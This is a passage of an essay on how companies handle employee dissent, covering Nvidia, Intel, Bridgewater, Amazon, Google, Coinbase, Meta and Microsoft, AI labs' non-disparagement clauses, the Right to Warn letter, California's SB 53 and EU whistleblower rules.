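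In Kim's account, Huang asked the engineers how they could have failed to see the problem, and said that someone should have raised a hand. If nobody had noticed the flaw, a public review would teach engineers to look for it next time. But if somebody had noticed and was afraid to say so, a furious speech to the whole company was unlikely to encourage the next person to speak up. Huang later reflected that getting Nvidia's teams to work together was ultimately his own responsibility.

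### Why people stay

Huang's best evidence that public criticism doesn't drive people away is Nvidia's low turnover, which was 2.5% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to company figures reported by Fore. About one employee in five had been there for at least ten years, and two in five for at least five. Huang also likes long service for its own sake, and told Collison that craft "can only be achieved with tenure" (joel.is' *Patrick Collison and Jensen Huang discussing craft and tenure*).

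He is also reluctant to fire people, since he thinks a struggling employee can usually improve. "I'd rather torture you into greatness because I believe in you," he told Collison, adding that he was speaking tongue-in-cheek (Berger (2024), in *Nvidia’s CEO would rather ‘torture employees to greatness’ than fire them*). This reluctance gives real protection to anyone who admits a mistake, but only against part of what people fear. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees worried more about being labelled a troublemaker than about retaliation. If a boss never fires anyone but rebukes people in front of their colleagues, employees have much less reason to fear losing their jobs but may become more afraid of getting a bad reputation.

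Nvidia's low turnover is weaker evidence for its culture because its shares have risen so much. They gained 3,776% between the start of 2019 and August 2024, according to *This Firm's Workers Are Millionaires* (2024), a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV. Employees typically receive grants of shares in instalments over four years, and they give up the remainder if they leave. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of $200,000 and the share price rises tenfold over her first two years. The half she hasn't yet received was worth $100,000 when she joined and is now worth $1 million, so she has a strong financial reason to stay even if she dislikes the meetings.

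Staff can also buy shares at a discount. Witt told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, that Huang once improved the terms after the share price fell by 50% or 60% and upset employees. The new terms let employees apply the discount to any share price from the previous two years. With the 15% discount that Berger describes, an employee could pay $8.50 for a share that had since risen from $10 to $100.

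The timing also suggests that money played a large part. Turnover fell from 5.3% to 2.7% after the company's value passed $1 trillion, NDTV reports, and Huang had already been criticising people in public for many years. Still, 5.3% was far below the 17.7% that Nvidia gives for the chip industry. Years when the shares did badly would be a fairer test. An interviewer at Stanford told Huang that none of his leadership team had left when the shares lost 80% of their value, and he joked that they were unemployable. That is some evidence of loyalty among executives, but little evidence about engineers several levels down. Witt says engineers also stay because they believe they are working on the most important technology of all time.

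The fact that people stay at Nvidia doesn't show that they speak up. In Hirschman's terms, share grants make exit expensive. That could strengthen voice, because people who can't easily leave have more reason to fix what annoys them, but they also have more to lose by annoying somebody powerful. Kim told Hickey that Huang gives extra bonuses and shares on the spot to people he thinks are promising, so his impression of an employee can be worth a lot of money.

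### What former employees say

Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees for its 2024 article. All of them asked for anonymity because they feared retribution, although the company's chief executive wants staff to question everything. A former technical support worker said he was expected to work seven days a week, often until one or two in the morning, and that several meetings had turned into yelling fights. His supervisor had more than 100 direct reports. A woman who worked in marketing until 2022 attended seven to ten meetings a day, each with more than 30 people and often with fighting and shouting. She put up with it for two years because of the "golden handcuffs" of her shares.

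Her other complaint is that people fought for Huang's attention instead of working together. This challenges his central argument, that open meetings and a flat structure do away with politics. If 60 executives share one boss who makes decisions in meetings and distributes rewards, they may try to impress him there instead of lobbying him privately.

These are ten people out of about 30,000, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But most of the favourable accounts come from people with a stake in the company. Kim found early employees eager to have their story told, and Huang's 97% approval rating on the review site Glassdoor comes from staff, many of whom had become rich from their shares. One former salesman told Bloomberg that working there was "like Disneyland". Rene Haas, who left Nvidia and now runs the chip designer Arm, praised the structure for its "transparency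 and speed" (Ma (2024), in *Jensen Huang created a unique culture at Nvidia*). Huang's meeting rules, his reluctance to fire people and the turnover figures are well documented, although mostly by Huang and Nvidia. Outsiders have much less evidence of how often people shout, or how many employees keep quiet because of it.

### Intel and constructive confrontation

Andy Grove ran Intel, then the world's leading chipmaker, from 1987 to 1998, and had shaped its habits since its founding in 1968. He called his method constructive confrontation, and its central rule was to attack the problem, not the person. In "How to Make Confrontation Work for You", a 1984 essay for *Fortune*, Grove said that the method didn't mean being loud or rude or assigning blame. Employees were supposed to raise a problem directly with the people who could solve it, as soon as they saw it, in a businesslike way.

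Robert Sutton, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, describes in *The No Asshole Rule* (2007) how Intel trained its full-time employees to attack the problem and not the person. The trainers warned that when arguments turn into personal attacks, only the loudest people get a hearing, and the others come to accept the nastiness and eventually leave the company. Grove did not always live up to the rule. Tim Jackson's *Inside Intel* (1997) portrays him as a boss who shouted at subordinates, and they may have felt personally attacked.

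Grove differed from Huang most sharply on private meetings. His handbook, *High Output Management* (1983), recommends regular one-to-one meetings of at least an hour, with the junior person setting the agenda. Grove thought these meetings were the best place to raise vague worries, including those the employee had no evidence for yet. Under his system, the engineer could discuss her suspicion about her test with her manager before deciding whether to raise it with the group, whereas Huang would want the group to hear it at once.

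The same book sets out three stages for a decision: free discussion, a clear decision, and full support from everyone, including those who had argued against it. (Amazon has a similar rule, "disagree and commit".) Grove worried that managers with authority would overrule people with better technical knowledge, and that both sides would avoid saying anything that might make them look stupid, so he wanted rank to count for little during the discussion.

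In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove distinguished two kinds of fear that arguments for tough management often confuse. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming told managers to drive out fear, but Grove disagreed because he thought fear of losing to competitors kept a company alert. He also thought that fear of punishment for bringing bad news was among the most harmful things that could happen to a company. Removing that fear takes years of consistent behaviour, he wrote, and a single incident can bring it back. Grove is the best-known defender of confrontation, but his position is quite close to Edmondson's. Both would say that nobody should suffer for what they said in a discussion, though they would disagree about how heated it may get.

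Intel's openness to confrontation also had limits. After the company dismissed an engineer, Ken Hamidi, he emailed thousands of its employees, criticising how it treated staff. Intel sued him, and the California Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2003. Hamidi no longer worked there, so his case is weak evidence about arguments inside Intel's meetings. But it shows that a company can welcome confrontation over engineering problems and still go to court over criticism of its employment practices.

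### Bridgewater's recordings and ratings

Ray Dalio founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund. He went further than either chipmaker by turning criticism into data. As he explains in *Principles* (2017), Bridgewater recorded nearly all its meetings and let staff listen to the recordings, so they could check what others had said about them. He called this radical transparency. In meetings, staff used an app called the Dot Collector to rate one another from 1 to 10 on dozens of qualities, such as open-mindedness, and everyone could see the scores as they came in.

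The ratings then affected decisions. Bridgewater gave more weight to the votes of people with a better record on the subject, which Dalio called believability weighting. Suppose five junior analysts, each with a weight of 1, want to make an investment, and three senior analysts, each with a weight of 3, oppose it. The junior analysts win a simple vote by five to three but lose the weighted one by nine to five. Dalio argues that a good argument from an expert shouldn't count the same as a guess from a beginner. But the method depends on accurate weights, and a person who has rarely been allowed to decide anything has had little chance to build a record.

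Dalio has offered better evidence than Huang that employees criticised their boss. In a 2017 TED talk he showed an email in which an employee gave him a D-minus for coming to a client meeting unprepared, and he described a researcher who rated him 3 out of 10 during a meeting. He chose both examples himself, and an executive looks good when he publishes his own bad grades. But the examples are specific, and in them junior people criticised the founder by the same method he used on everyone else.

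Rob Copeland, a journalist who covered the firm for years, gives a much darker account in *The Fund* (2023). He reports that Dalio reduced an executive to tears in a recorded meeting and that the firm later played the recording to other people as a lesson. He also reports that after Dalio's scores slipped, staff changed the software to make him the standard of believability, and other people's low ratings could no longer lower his score. Dalio has dismissed the book as sensational and inaccurate. If Copeland is right, the system exempted Dalio from the scrutiny it applied to everyone else, even though his errors would do the most damage.

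Many new recruits left Bridgewater within their first 18 months, which Dalio attributed to the difficulty of adapting. Few people leave Nvidia, although both companies criticise people in front of their colleagues. Bridgewater was a private firm, and most of its staff had no fast-rising public shares to stay for. The two firms differ in many other ways, but the contrast is one more reason not to take Nvidia's low turnover as a sign that employees approve of its meetings.

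### What it takes for criticism to travel upward

Huang readily criticises the people who work for him. For the method to work in both directions, an employee has to be able to tell him he is wrong, in the same room and in the same tone.

To challenge a decision, an employee needs the relevant facts. Nvidia does well here because Huang shares information widely and explains his reasoning, which lets her point out false assumptions. She also has to believe that objecting won't hurt her later. Huang's reluctance to fire people helps reassure her, though he still controls bonuses and shares.

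Public criticism also requires that the decision still be open. Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he has often already made up his mind while he is still reasoning aloud with his staff. He then uses new discoveries and outside news to "shape everybody else's belief system", sometimes for years, so that everyone agrees by the day he announces the decision. He sees this as bringing people along, and it is kinder than a surprise announcement. But an employee who hears him reason through a question can't easily tell whether he is asking for objections or preparing her to agree. Complete agreement on the day may mean that he persuaded everybody, or that the doubters saw what he would decide and did not object.

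Finally, the boss has to take criticism by the same rules he sets for others. Huang's statements on this are encouraging, though they are only his own account. He told his Stanford audience that he gives his direct reports constant reviews and that "they provide the same to me". He also describes them as better at their jobs than he is.

Cases of employees changing Huang's mind are harder to find than stories of him correcting them. The best-known candidate is Nvidia's move into AI. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Ma summarises, "Top-5 Things" emails helped Huang decide years ago that the company should do more to speed up computing work on its chips. Founders adds that machine learning had kept coming up in those emails. If so, low-ranking staff influenced the most valuable decision the company ever made. At Stanford, Huang instead credited researchers who had come to Nvidia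 for help with deep learning when he didn't know what it was. Both accounts can be true. In either case, people brought him an opportunity he had overlooked, which is promotive voice, and nobody had to tell him that a plan of his was bad.

It is difficult to find a published case in which an employee openly opposed a decision Huang had announced and he reversed it. Such arguments may well take place in meetings that outsiders never hear about, and Huang, who says he is wrong half the time, has presumably lost some of them. But Nvidia's admirers have had good reason to tell such a story, and they have told dozens about his rebukes.

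Almost all the documented arguments at Nvidia concern chips, schedules and markets. Witt's *The Thinking Machine* gives a rare account of how Huang responds to a question about whether the company's work is dangerous. Near the end of the book, Witt describes playing Huang an old recording of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who predicted that machines would come to out-think people, and asking him about the risks of AI. Huang lost his temper and berated him. Witt was a journalist with no career at Nvidia to protect, and an employee would have had much more to lose by asking the same question in front of 60 people.

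## The case for limiting debate at work

Andy Grove wanted people at Intel to argue hard, but he also wanted the arguments to end. Many executives agree that a company may close a debate once it has made its decision, or when the subject has little to do with its work. They may still value dissent, but they think argument uses up time and goodwill, and that somebody has to decide when it has gone on long enough.

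The simplest argument for limiting debate is that a company has to act before everyone agrees. If each of a dozen engineers can reopen a launch date every week, the most stubborn one ends up setting it. Managers also answer to shareholders, who elect the board that appoints the chief executive, and a contract that 5% of staff oppose may be one that the owners and most other employees want. Employers also have a legal reason to set limits, since a company that tolerates harassment on its message boards can be sued.

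Another reason to limit debate is that an open forum can silence people. Those who enjoy a fight post more than those who don't, and some employees stay out of a discussion when they expect insults. Leaks make this worse. Staff who think their words may appear on a hostile website will write less, and executives who expect leaks will share fewer plans. An engineer can't object to a plan she hasn't seen, so on this view some secrecy towards outsiders allows candour inside the company. At an AI company a leak could also be dangerous, for example if it revealed how to get round a model's safeguards.

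### Disagree and commit

The best-known rule for ending an argument is "disagree and commit". People may oppose a decision while it is still open, but once it is made, everyone carries it out. Scott McNealy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was using the phrase by 1991, though people often credit Grove with the idea.

In Grove's model of free discussion, clear decision and full support, anyone in the meeting may object until the group decides. If no consensus forms, the most senior person makes the decision. Grove thought it "destructive" for that person to use rank any earlier, because the others would hold back until they knew the boss's view. He cited a manager at an American car company whose superiors told him, when they fired him, that successful people there waited to hear their bosses' opinions and then supported them.

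Grove also wanted managers to settle six things in advance: what needs to be decided, by when, who will decide, whom they must consult, who can veto the decision and who needs to hear about it. When Intel was expanding a factory in the Philippines, it had to choose between building upwards beside the existing plant and buying cheaper land some distance away. Two construction managers and two manufacturing managers had about a month to decide, and Grove could veto their choice, so anyone with an objection knew whom to persuade and by when.

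Grove wrote that full support "does not necessarily mean agreement". The objector has to back the decision in earnest but may still think it is wrong. Grove admitted that middle managers found this harder to practise than to accept in theory.

Amazon's *Leadership Principles* require leaders to object politely when they think a decision is wrong, even if doing so is awkward or tiring, and not to give way for the sake of harmony. Once there is a decision, "they commit wholly".

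Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, explained the rule in his 2016 letter to shareholders. His team wanted to make a show for Amazon Studios. Bezos told them that he doubted it would be interesting enough, that it would be complicated to produce, that the terms weren't very good and that Amazon had plenty of other opportunities. The team disagreed, and he wrote back straight away that he would "disagree and commit", so they didn't have to spend weeks winning him over. He stressed that he had given his honest view, the team had weighed it, and he had then sincerely backed their choice, rather than privately dismissing the idea as a mistake too small to fight about.

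The example is attractive because the boss gave way, but he risked little by doing so. Bezos could have cancelled the show later, and a flop would have cost Amazon some money. An engineer who commits to her manager's decision can't cancel the product, and if it is unsafe, the people it hurts had no part in the discussion. The question Bezos suggests asking a doubtful colleague, "will you gamble with me on it?", is fair when only the company's money is at risk.

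His argument for speed also depends on mistakes being cheap to fix. He thinks managers should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like, and use a lighter process for those they can reverse. Suppose a team has a 75% chance of choosing correctly today and a 90% chance after another month of study, which would cost $1 million. If a wrong choice costs $2 million to undo, waiting saves an average of $300,000 (15% of $2 million), which is less than the study costs. If a wrong choice costs $20 million to undo, waiting saves an average of $3 million, so the team should wait. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is closer to the $20 million case, because the developer can't take them back once other people have downloaded them.

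Bezos made an exception for teams whose aims conflict. He wrote that more meetings won't help them, and that the side with more stamina will win if they keep arguing, so they should take the dispute to senior managers quickly. Amazon's decision to let outside sellers compete with it on its own product pages caused many such disputes. Quick escalation gives people who disagree with the company's direction a faster hearing, but the senior managers who hear them may have chosen that direction.

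### Google's narrowing forums

Google used to encourage its staff to challenge managers and one another, and its founders credited that openness with much of the company's success. Employees debated on thousands of internal email lists. According to Fin24's *Google doesn’t want staff debating politics at work anymore*, they used internal message boards to organise against a search engine for China and an image-recognition system for the US military, and helped to end both. Some conservative employees were accused of using the same systems to harass liberal colleagues. Kevin Cernekee, a Republican engineer whom Google dismissed in 2018, complained of bullying over political views.

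In August 2017 a memo by James Damore, a Google engineer, spread through the company and then outside it. Damore criticised Google's diversity programmes and argued that biological differences help to explain why fewer women than men work in technology. Google fired him on 7 August. *Note to employees from CEO Sundar Pichai* told staff that much of the memo was "fair to debate", but that parts of it broke the code of conduct by promoting harmful stereotypes about colleagues.

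Three days later Pichai cancelled a company-wide meeting on the subject just before it was due to start. *Google CEO Cancels Town Hall on Anti-Diversity Memo* (Abrams, 2017) reported that someone had leaked the questions employees had submitted, and that some employees said strangers were harassing them online. This is the clearest example at Google of a leak silencing employees, who in this case were using an approved channel to ask their executives questions.

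Damore complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees who act together over their working conditions. He withdrew the complaint in January 2018 to concentrate on a lawsuit, but an agency lawyer had already written an opinion that his remarks about women were "so harmful, discriminatory, and disruptive" that the law did not protect them, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Agency lawyers reached a different conclusion about another Google engineer, who had received a final written warning for comments on the company's diversity initiative. They thought the comments were insensitive but not abusive, and that Google could not punish the engineer for them, according to the law firm LCW. These opinions were not rulings, but they suggest that Google had more freedom to punish demeaning remarks about colleagues than to punish opposition to its diversity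 policy.

On 23 August 2019 Google issued new guidelines that banned trolling, name-calling and personal attacks, and discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" during the working day. According to HR Dive, a Google spokeswoman said that incivility had been rising for a year and that employees wanted clearer rules.

The guidelines also covered talk about Google's own work. Google told employees not to "assume you have the full story" and to avoid false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in its products. Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics* interpreted this as an attempt to curb campaigns like the one against the Chinese search engine. Google created a team to oversee discussions and added a button for reporting posts. The company could see who had reported a post, but colleagues could not. Google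 set no fixed penalties and judged each case separately. Personnel Today noted that the guidelines left staff "free to raise concerns" and debate what the company did.

The next big dispute was about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices to oppose it, and on 17 April Google fired 28 people over the protests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster*. The organisers later said that about 50 people had been fired. Google said that protesters had obstructed colleagues' work and kept them out of parts of its buildings. A company could punish that conduct whatever the protest was about.

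The day after the first dismissals, Pichai told staff about a reorganisation of Google's AI teams in *Building for our AI future*. In the last section, "Mission first", he praised Google's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" but called the company a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", because it had to be a trusted source of information for all its users and the moment was too important for distraction. The section didn't mention the sit-ins, and he didn't say whether arguing calmly against Nimbus on an internal forum would count as debating Google's work or politics.

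### Coinbase's offer to leave

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had set out a similar policy in September 2020. A staff walkout over the company's position on Black Lives Matter appears to have prompted it, according to *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy* (Roberts, 2020). Employees were no longer to debate causes or candidates unrelated to work, take on activism outside the company's mission, or expect Coinbase to represent their personal beliefs.

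In extracts from the post reproduced on pelayoarbues, a reader's website, Armstrong argued that activism distracts and divides staff, and he cited Google and Facebook as warnings. He believed most employees wanted work to be a "refuge" from the divisions outside it. He also argued that people with different backgrounds may agree that something is a problem but disagree about the solution, so a company that takes sides will leave some of them out. He wanted everyone "to feel safe disagreeing on the work itself", which is close to what Edmondson asks of a team.

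Armstrong offered four to six months' severance pay to anyone who didn't want to stay on these terms. By 8 October about 60 people, or 5% of the staff, had accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Lose Dozens of Staffers Over Ban on Politicking* (2020) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that around 8% had shown interest. Armstrong said members of minority groups were not over-represented among those leaving.

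A year later Armstrong called the policy "one of the most positive changes" he had made, in a thread that Upcarta copied. He said that Coinbase was more united and could now hire talented people who were tired of politics at their old employers. He may well be right about hiring, but a company that pays its unhappiest 5% to leave will look more united even if nobody else changes their mind. Neither the departures nor his satisfaction shows whether the people who stayed spoke up more about the work. To find out, Coinbase would have had to ask them, before and after the policy, how often they had kept a concern to themselves.

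A petition tested this boundary in June 2022, when employees called for the removal of several top executives. They objected to how Coinbase was run, which is hard to call unrelated to its mission. Fortune reported that Armstrong told them to "quit and find a company to work at that you believe in". In Hirschman's terms, he responded to voice by recommending exit. The petitioners had also gone public, which few chief executives would welcome, so his reply is weak evidence of how he would have treated the same criticism in a meeting.

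### Restrictions since 2025

Microsoft's restrictions have centred on its contracts with Israel. In May 2025, The Verge reported that employees had found the company blocking or delaying emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". Microsoft said it was trying to reduce unsolicited political emails that activists had sent to tens of thousands of colleagues. Most people would sympathise with the recipients, but such a filter can't distinguish a mass mailing from an engineer's question to her manager about a customer. In August Microsoft dismissed four employees over protests that included a sit-in in its president's office. A month later it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft had good grounds to punish the sit-in, but the protesters were right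 that the contracts needed scrutiny.

By early 2019, Meta had barred staff from discussing politics and religion on its internal forums. In February 2025 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded to an employee's comment about recent policy changes by suggesting that the person consider working elsewhere (Dorisca, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Tells Employees To 'Consider Working Elsewhere'*, 2025). In 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, and employees accused it of surveillance over an internal project to train AI (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026). People who think their employer is watching may be more careful about what they write, even though monitoring itself isn't a rule about speech.

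Google's employees still protest openly. In July 2026 nearly 100 of them rallied outside its California headquarters and delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). They wanted Google to offer voluntary departures before layoffs and to guarantee severance pay. American labour law protects demands like these much more firmly than objections to an employer's choice of customers, so the rally doesn't show that staff feel equally free to criticise a military contract.

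### When a rule stops the wrong objection

Critics of these policies worry most about what counts as politics. An engineer who says a model is too unreliable to help choose military targets is making a claim about error rates and also questioning a contract, so her manager can call the objection technical or political. An opinion piece in CoinDesk made a similar complaint about Coinbase, arguing that when a rule is vague, employees censor themselves more than the company asked.

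Defenders can point out that Google and Coinbase both expressly allow disagreement about the work. That helps the engineer with the suspicious test score, whose objection is plainly technical, but it helps her less if she says the company shouldn't be in a market at all. Google's warning against assuming "you have the full story" could keep her from raising even the technical objection, since she has only a suspicion and would need a week to check it. Detert and Edmondson found that employees already tend to believe they shouldn't speak without solid data, and an official rule gives them another reason to wait.

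A company could avoid much of this by regulating conduct rather than topics. Bans on insults, leaks and mass emails address most of the harm at Google in 2017 and Microsoft in 2025. They don't address Armstrong's worry about distraction, because polite arguments about an election also take up work time. He could reasonably keep elections off the company's forums, but the case for excluding the company's own contracts is much weaker, because employees are best placed to notice problems with them.

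"Disagree and commit" can go wrong in a similar way if managers treat commitment as a promise never to raise the matter again. Neither Grove nor Bezos meant that. Grove's diagram has a branch marked "if wrong", and Bezos told managers to recognise and correct bad decisions quickly. But someone has to notice that a decision was bad, and the people who opposed it often know best where to look for problems.

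Suppose the engineer argues for a week's delay, loses, and helps with the launch as she promised. Two days later she finds 40 of the test's 500 questions, word for word, in the training data. Nobody at the meeting knew this, so raising it wouldn't repeat the argument she lost. Her manager could have made it easier for her to speak up by agreeing at the meeting what would reopen the decision, such as any proof that test questions had leaked. Reporting the leak would then be part of the plan, and nobody could fairly accuse her of breaking her commitment.

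## The case for contracts, laws and formal channels that protect dissent

A manager who agrees to reopen a decision may change jobs before the new evidence arrives, or a vice-president may overrule the agreement. Even a kind manager can't rewrite an employment contract, restore cancelled shares or stop the legal department from sending a threatening letter. Some employees and lawmakers therefore think that people who challenge their company need rights they can enforce against it, and a procedure that requires somebody to answer them, so that they don't have to rely on anyone's goodwill.

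The case for formal protections is strongest when employees disagree with a company's direction, because the executives who chose that direction also control pay, contracts and lawyers. It also applies to former employees, who no longer have a team to feel safe in but may still know more about a model's faults than any regulator does.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI

A non-disparagement clause forbids current or former employees from criticising the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and never to disclose that promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. This is a harsher threat than losing unvested shares, as an Nvidia engineer does by leaving early. One OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he believed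 that refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, which gave the company a second way to pressure former staff. They could sell their equity mainly through occasional sales that OpenAI arranged with investors, and the paperwork allowed the company to exclude people from them. A former employee could therefore keep her equity but be unable to sell it.

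Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, and said it was removing the terms from its standard exit papers.

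Altman's statement that OpenAI never used the power may well be true, but the clause could still keep people quiet. Suppose a former researcher holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel it if she publicly criticises a launch. Her expected loss is $100,000, compared with $2,250 for the engineer with the suspicious test score, and the comment earns her nothing. A friendly team could reduce the engineer's expected loss, but reducing the researcher's would require a change to the contract.

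In July 2024 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, acknowledged that it too had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It said it had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later the same dispute arose at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over the company's military work, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar wording, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported on the clauses after examining one contract and interviewing two current employees. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*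 (2026) notes that both employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and that it has removed the part that applies after employment from new hires' contracts. It also pointed to its internal channels for raising safety concerns. The staff who objected wanted the words removed from the contracts they had already signed. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Post that even if it can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people", as quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

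Google's assurance reduces the risk. A judge would probably look unfavorably on a company that sued a former researcher after publicly saying it never does so. But executives can change a policy without the employee's consent, which they would need to amend a contract. An employee also has to guess whether the assurance covers criticism that seriously harms the company, such as testimony to Parliament about a military system.

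British law already weakens the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract can't stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which covers information about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety. The worker usually has to make the disclosure to her employer or a regulator, and the conditions for going to the press are much stricter. Liguori complained that Google's military contracts lacked adequate human oversight of automated killing, and that she felt ashamed to work there. A lawyer might be able to argue that the Act covers the first complaint, but not the second.

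*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that by 1 December the company was looking at amending existing contracts. Google hasn't disclosed how many people the clause covers. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with a term that restrictive. "Criticism is not disparagement," she said, but a clause that doesn't define disparagement leaves employees to judge the difference at their own risk.

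### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies turned these grievances into general demands in June 2024, in an open letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

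1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let these people raise risk-related concerns in public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
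4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because executives have good reason to fear leaks. The signatories tried to address this fear by accepting that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. That leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate. When a panel considers an employee's concern and rejects it, the employee may sincerely believe that the process failed while the company sincerely believes that it worked.

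OpenAI responded that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. But the letter was an appeal that no company had to answer.

### California's SB 53

California went further in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

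The Act protects any employee who reports a violation of it, such as a false public statement about a model's catastrophic risks or a failure to follow the framework. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no legal violation. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the definition of "covered employees". It might cover everyone who works on information security, or only the members of one safety team.

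The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. This part of the law therefore doesn't protect an employee who foresees 49 deaths, or one who expects a person to direct the model to carry out a cyberattack, however large.

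A covered employee can take a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has power over her or can fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Tech Policy Press adds that officers and directors don't receive reports in which they are accused of wrongdoing. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures. The Act gives no special protection to someone who takes her concern to a newspaper.

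Under the law, a covered employee needs only a good faith belief that there is a danger to use the anonymous channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to win a retaliation claim. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, be punished after her identity leaks, and have no claim under this part of the law.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. The bigger deterrent is a lawsuit, in which an employee can seek damages and a court order. The employer has to show that it would have acted the same way without her report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees, according to the California Legislature's summary. Contractors aren't covered because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to a California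 State Assembly committee analysis. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack and test their models.

SB 53 would give the engineer with the suspicious score less protection before the launch, when a warning would be easiest to act on, than after it. Testing models is probably enough to make her a covered employee, but "some questions may have leaked" falls well short of a specific and substantial danger, unless the test measured something like help with biological weapons. After the launch, if the company publishes the score as part of its risk assessment when it knows the test was contaminated, it may have made a materially misleading statement, which any employee can report. Her colleague who opposes the military contract gets almost no protection, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

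It is too early to say whether the Act has encouraged anyone to speak up. According to the text in AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, the Attorney General doesn't have to publish the first anonymised summary of covered employees' reports until 1 January 2027.

### Europe and Washington

The European Union relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which covers many industries. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025.

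| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, as applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees only; for catastrophic risks that break no law, only staff who handle safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff; relatives and helpers also get protection |
| What they can report | Violations of the Act, and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws |
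| Where they can report | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can act | The company or a public authority; the public too, under set conditions |
| What they hear back | Monthly updates from large developers | An acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within about three months |

The European rules cover many more people than California's law. They also allow a worker to go public, for instance if the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the public faces imminent danger. This comes closer to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter than anything in California's law. California's law is wider in one respect, since a covered employee can report a grave danger that breaks no law. In Europe the worker has to connect her concern to a legal duty, but many safety concerns will qualify because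 the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither system covers an objection to a lawful customer.

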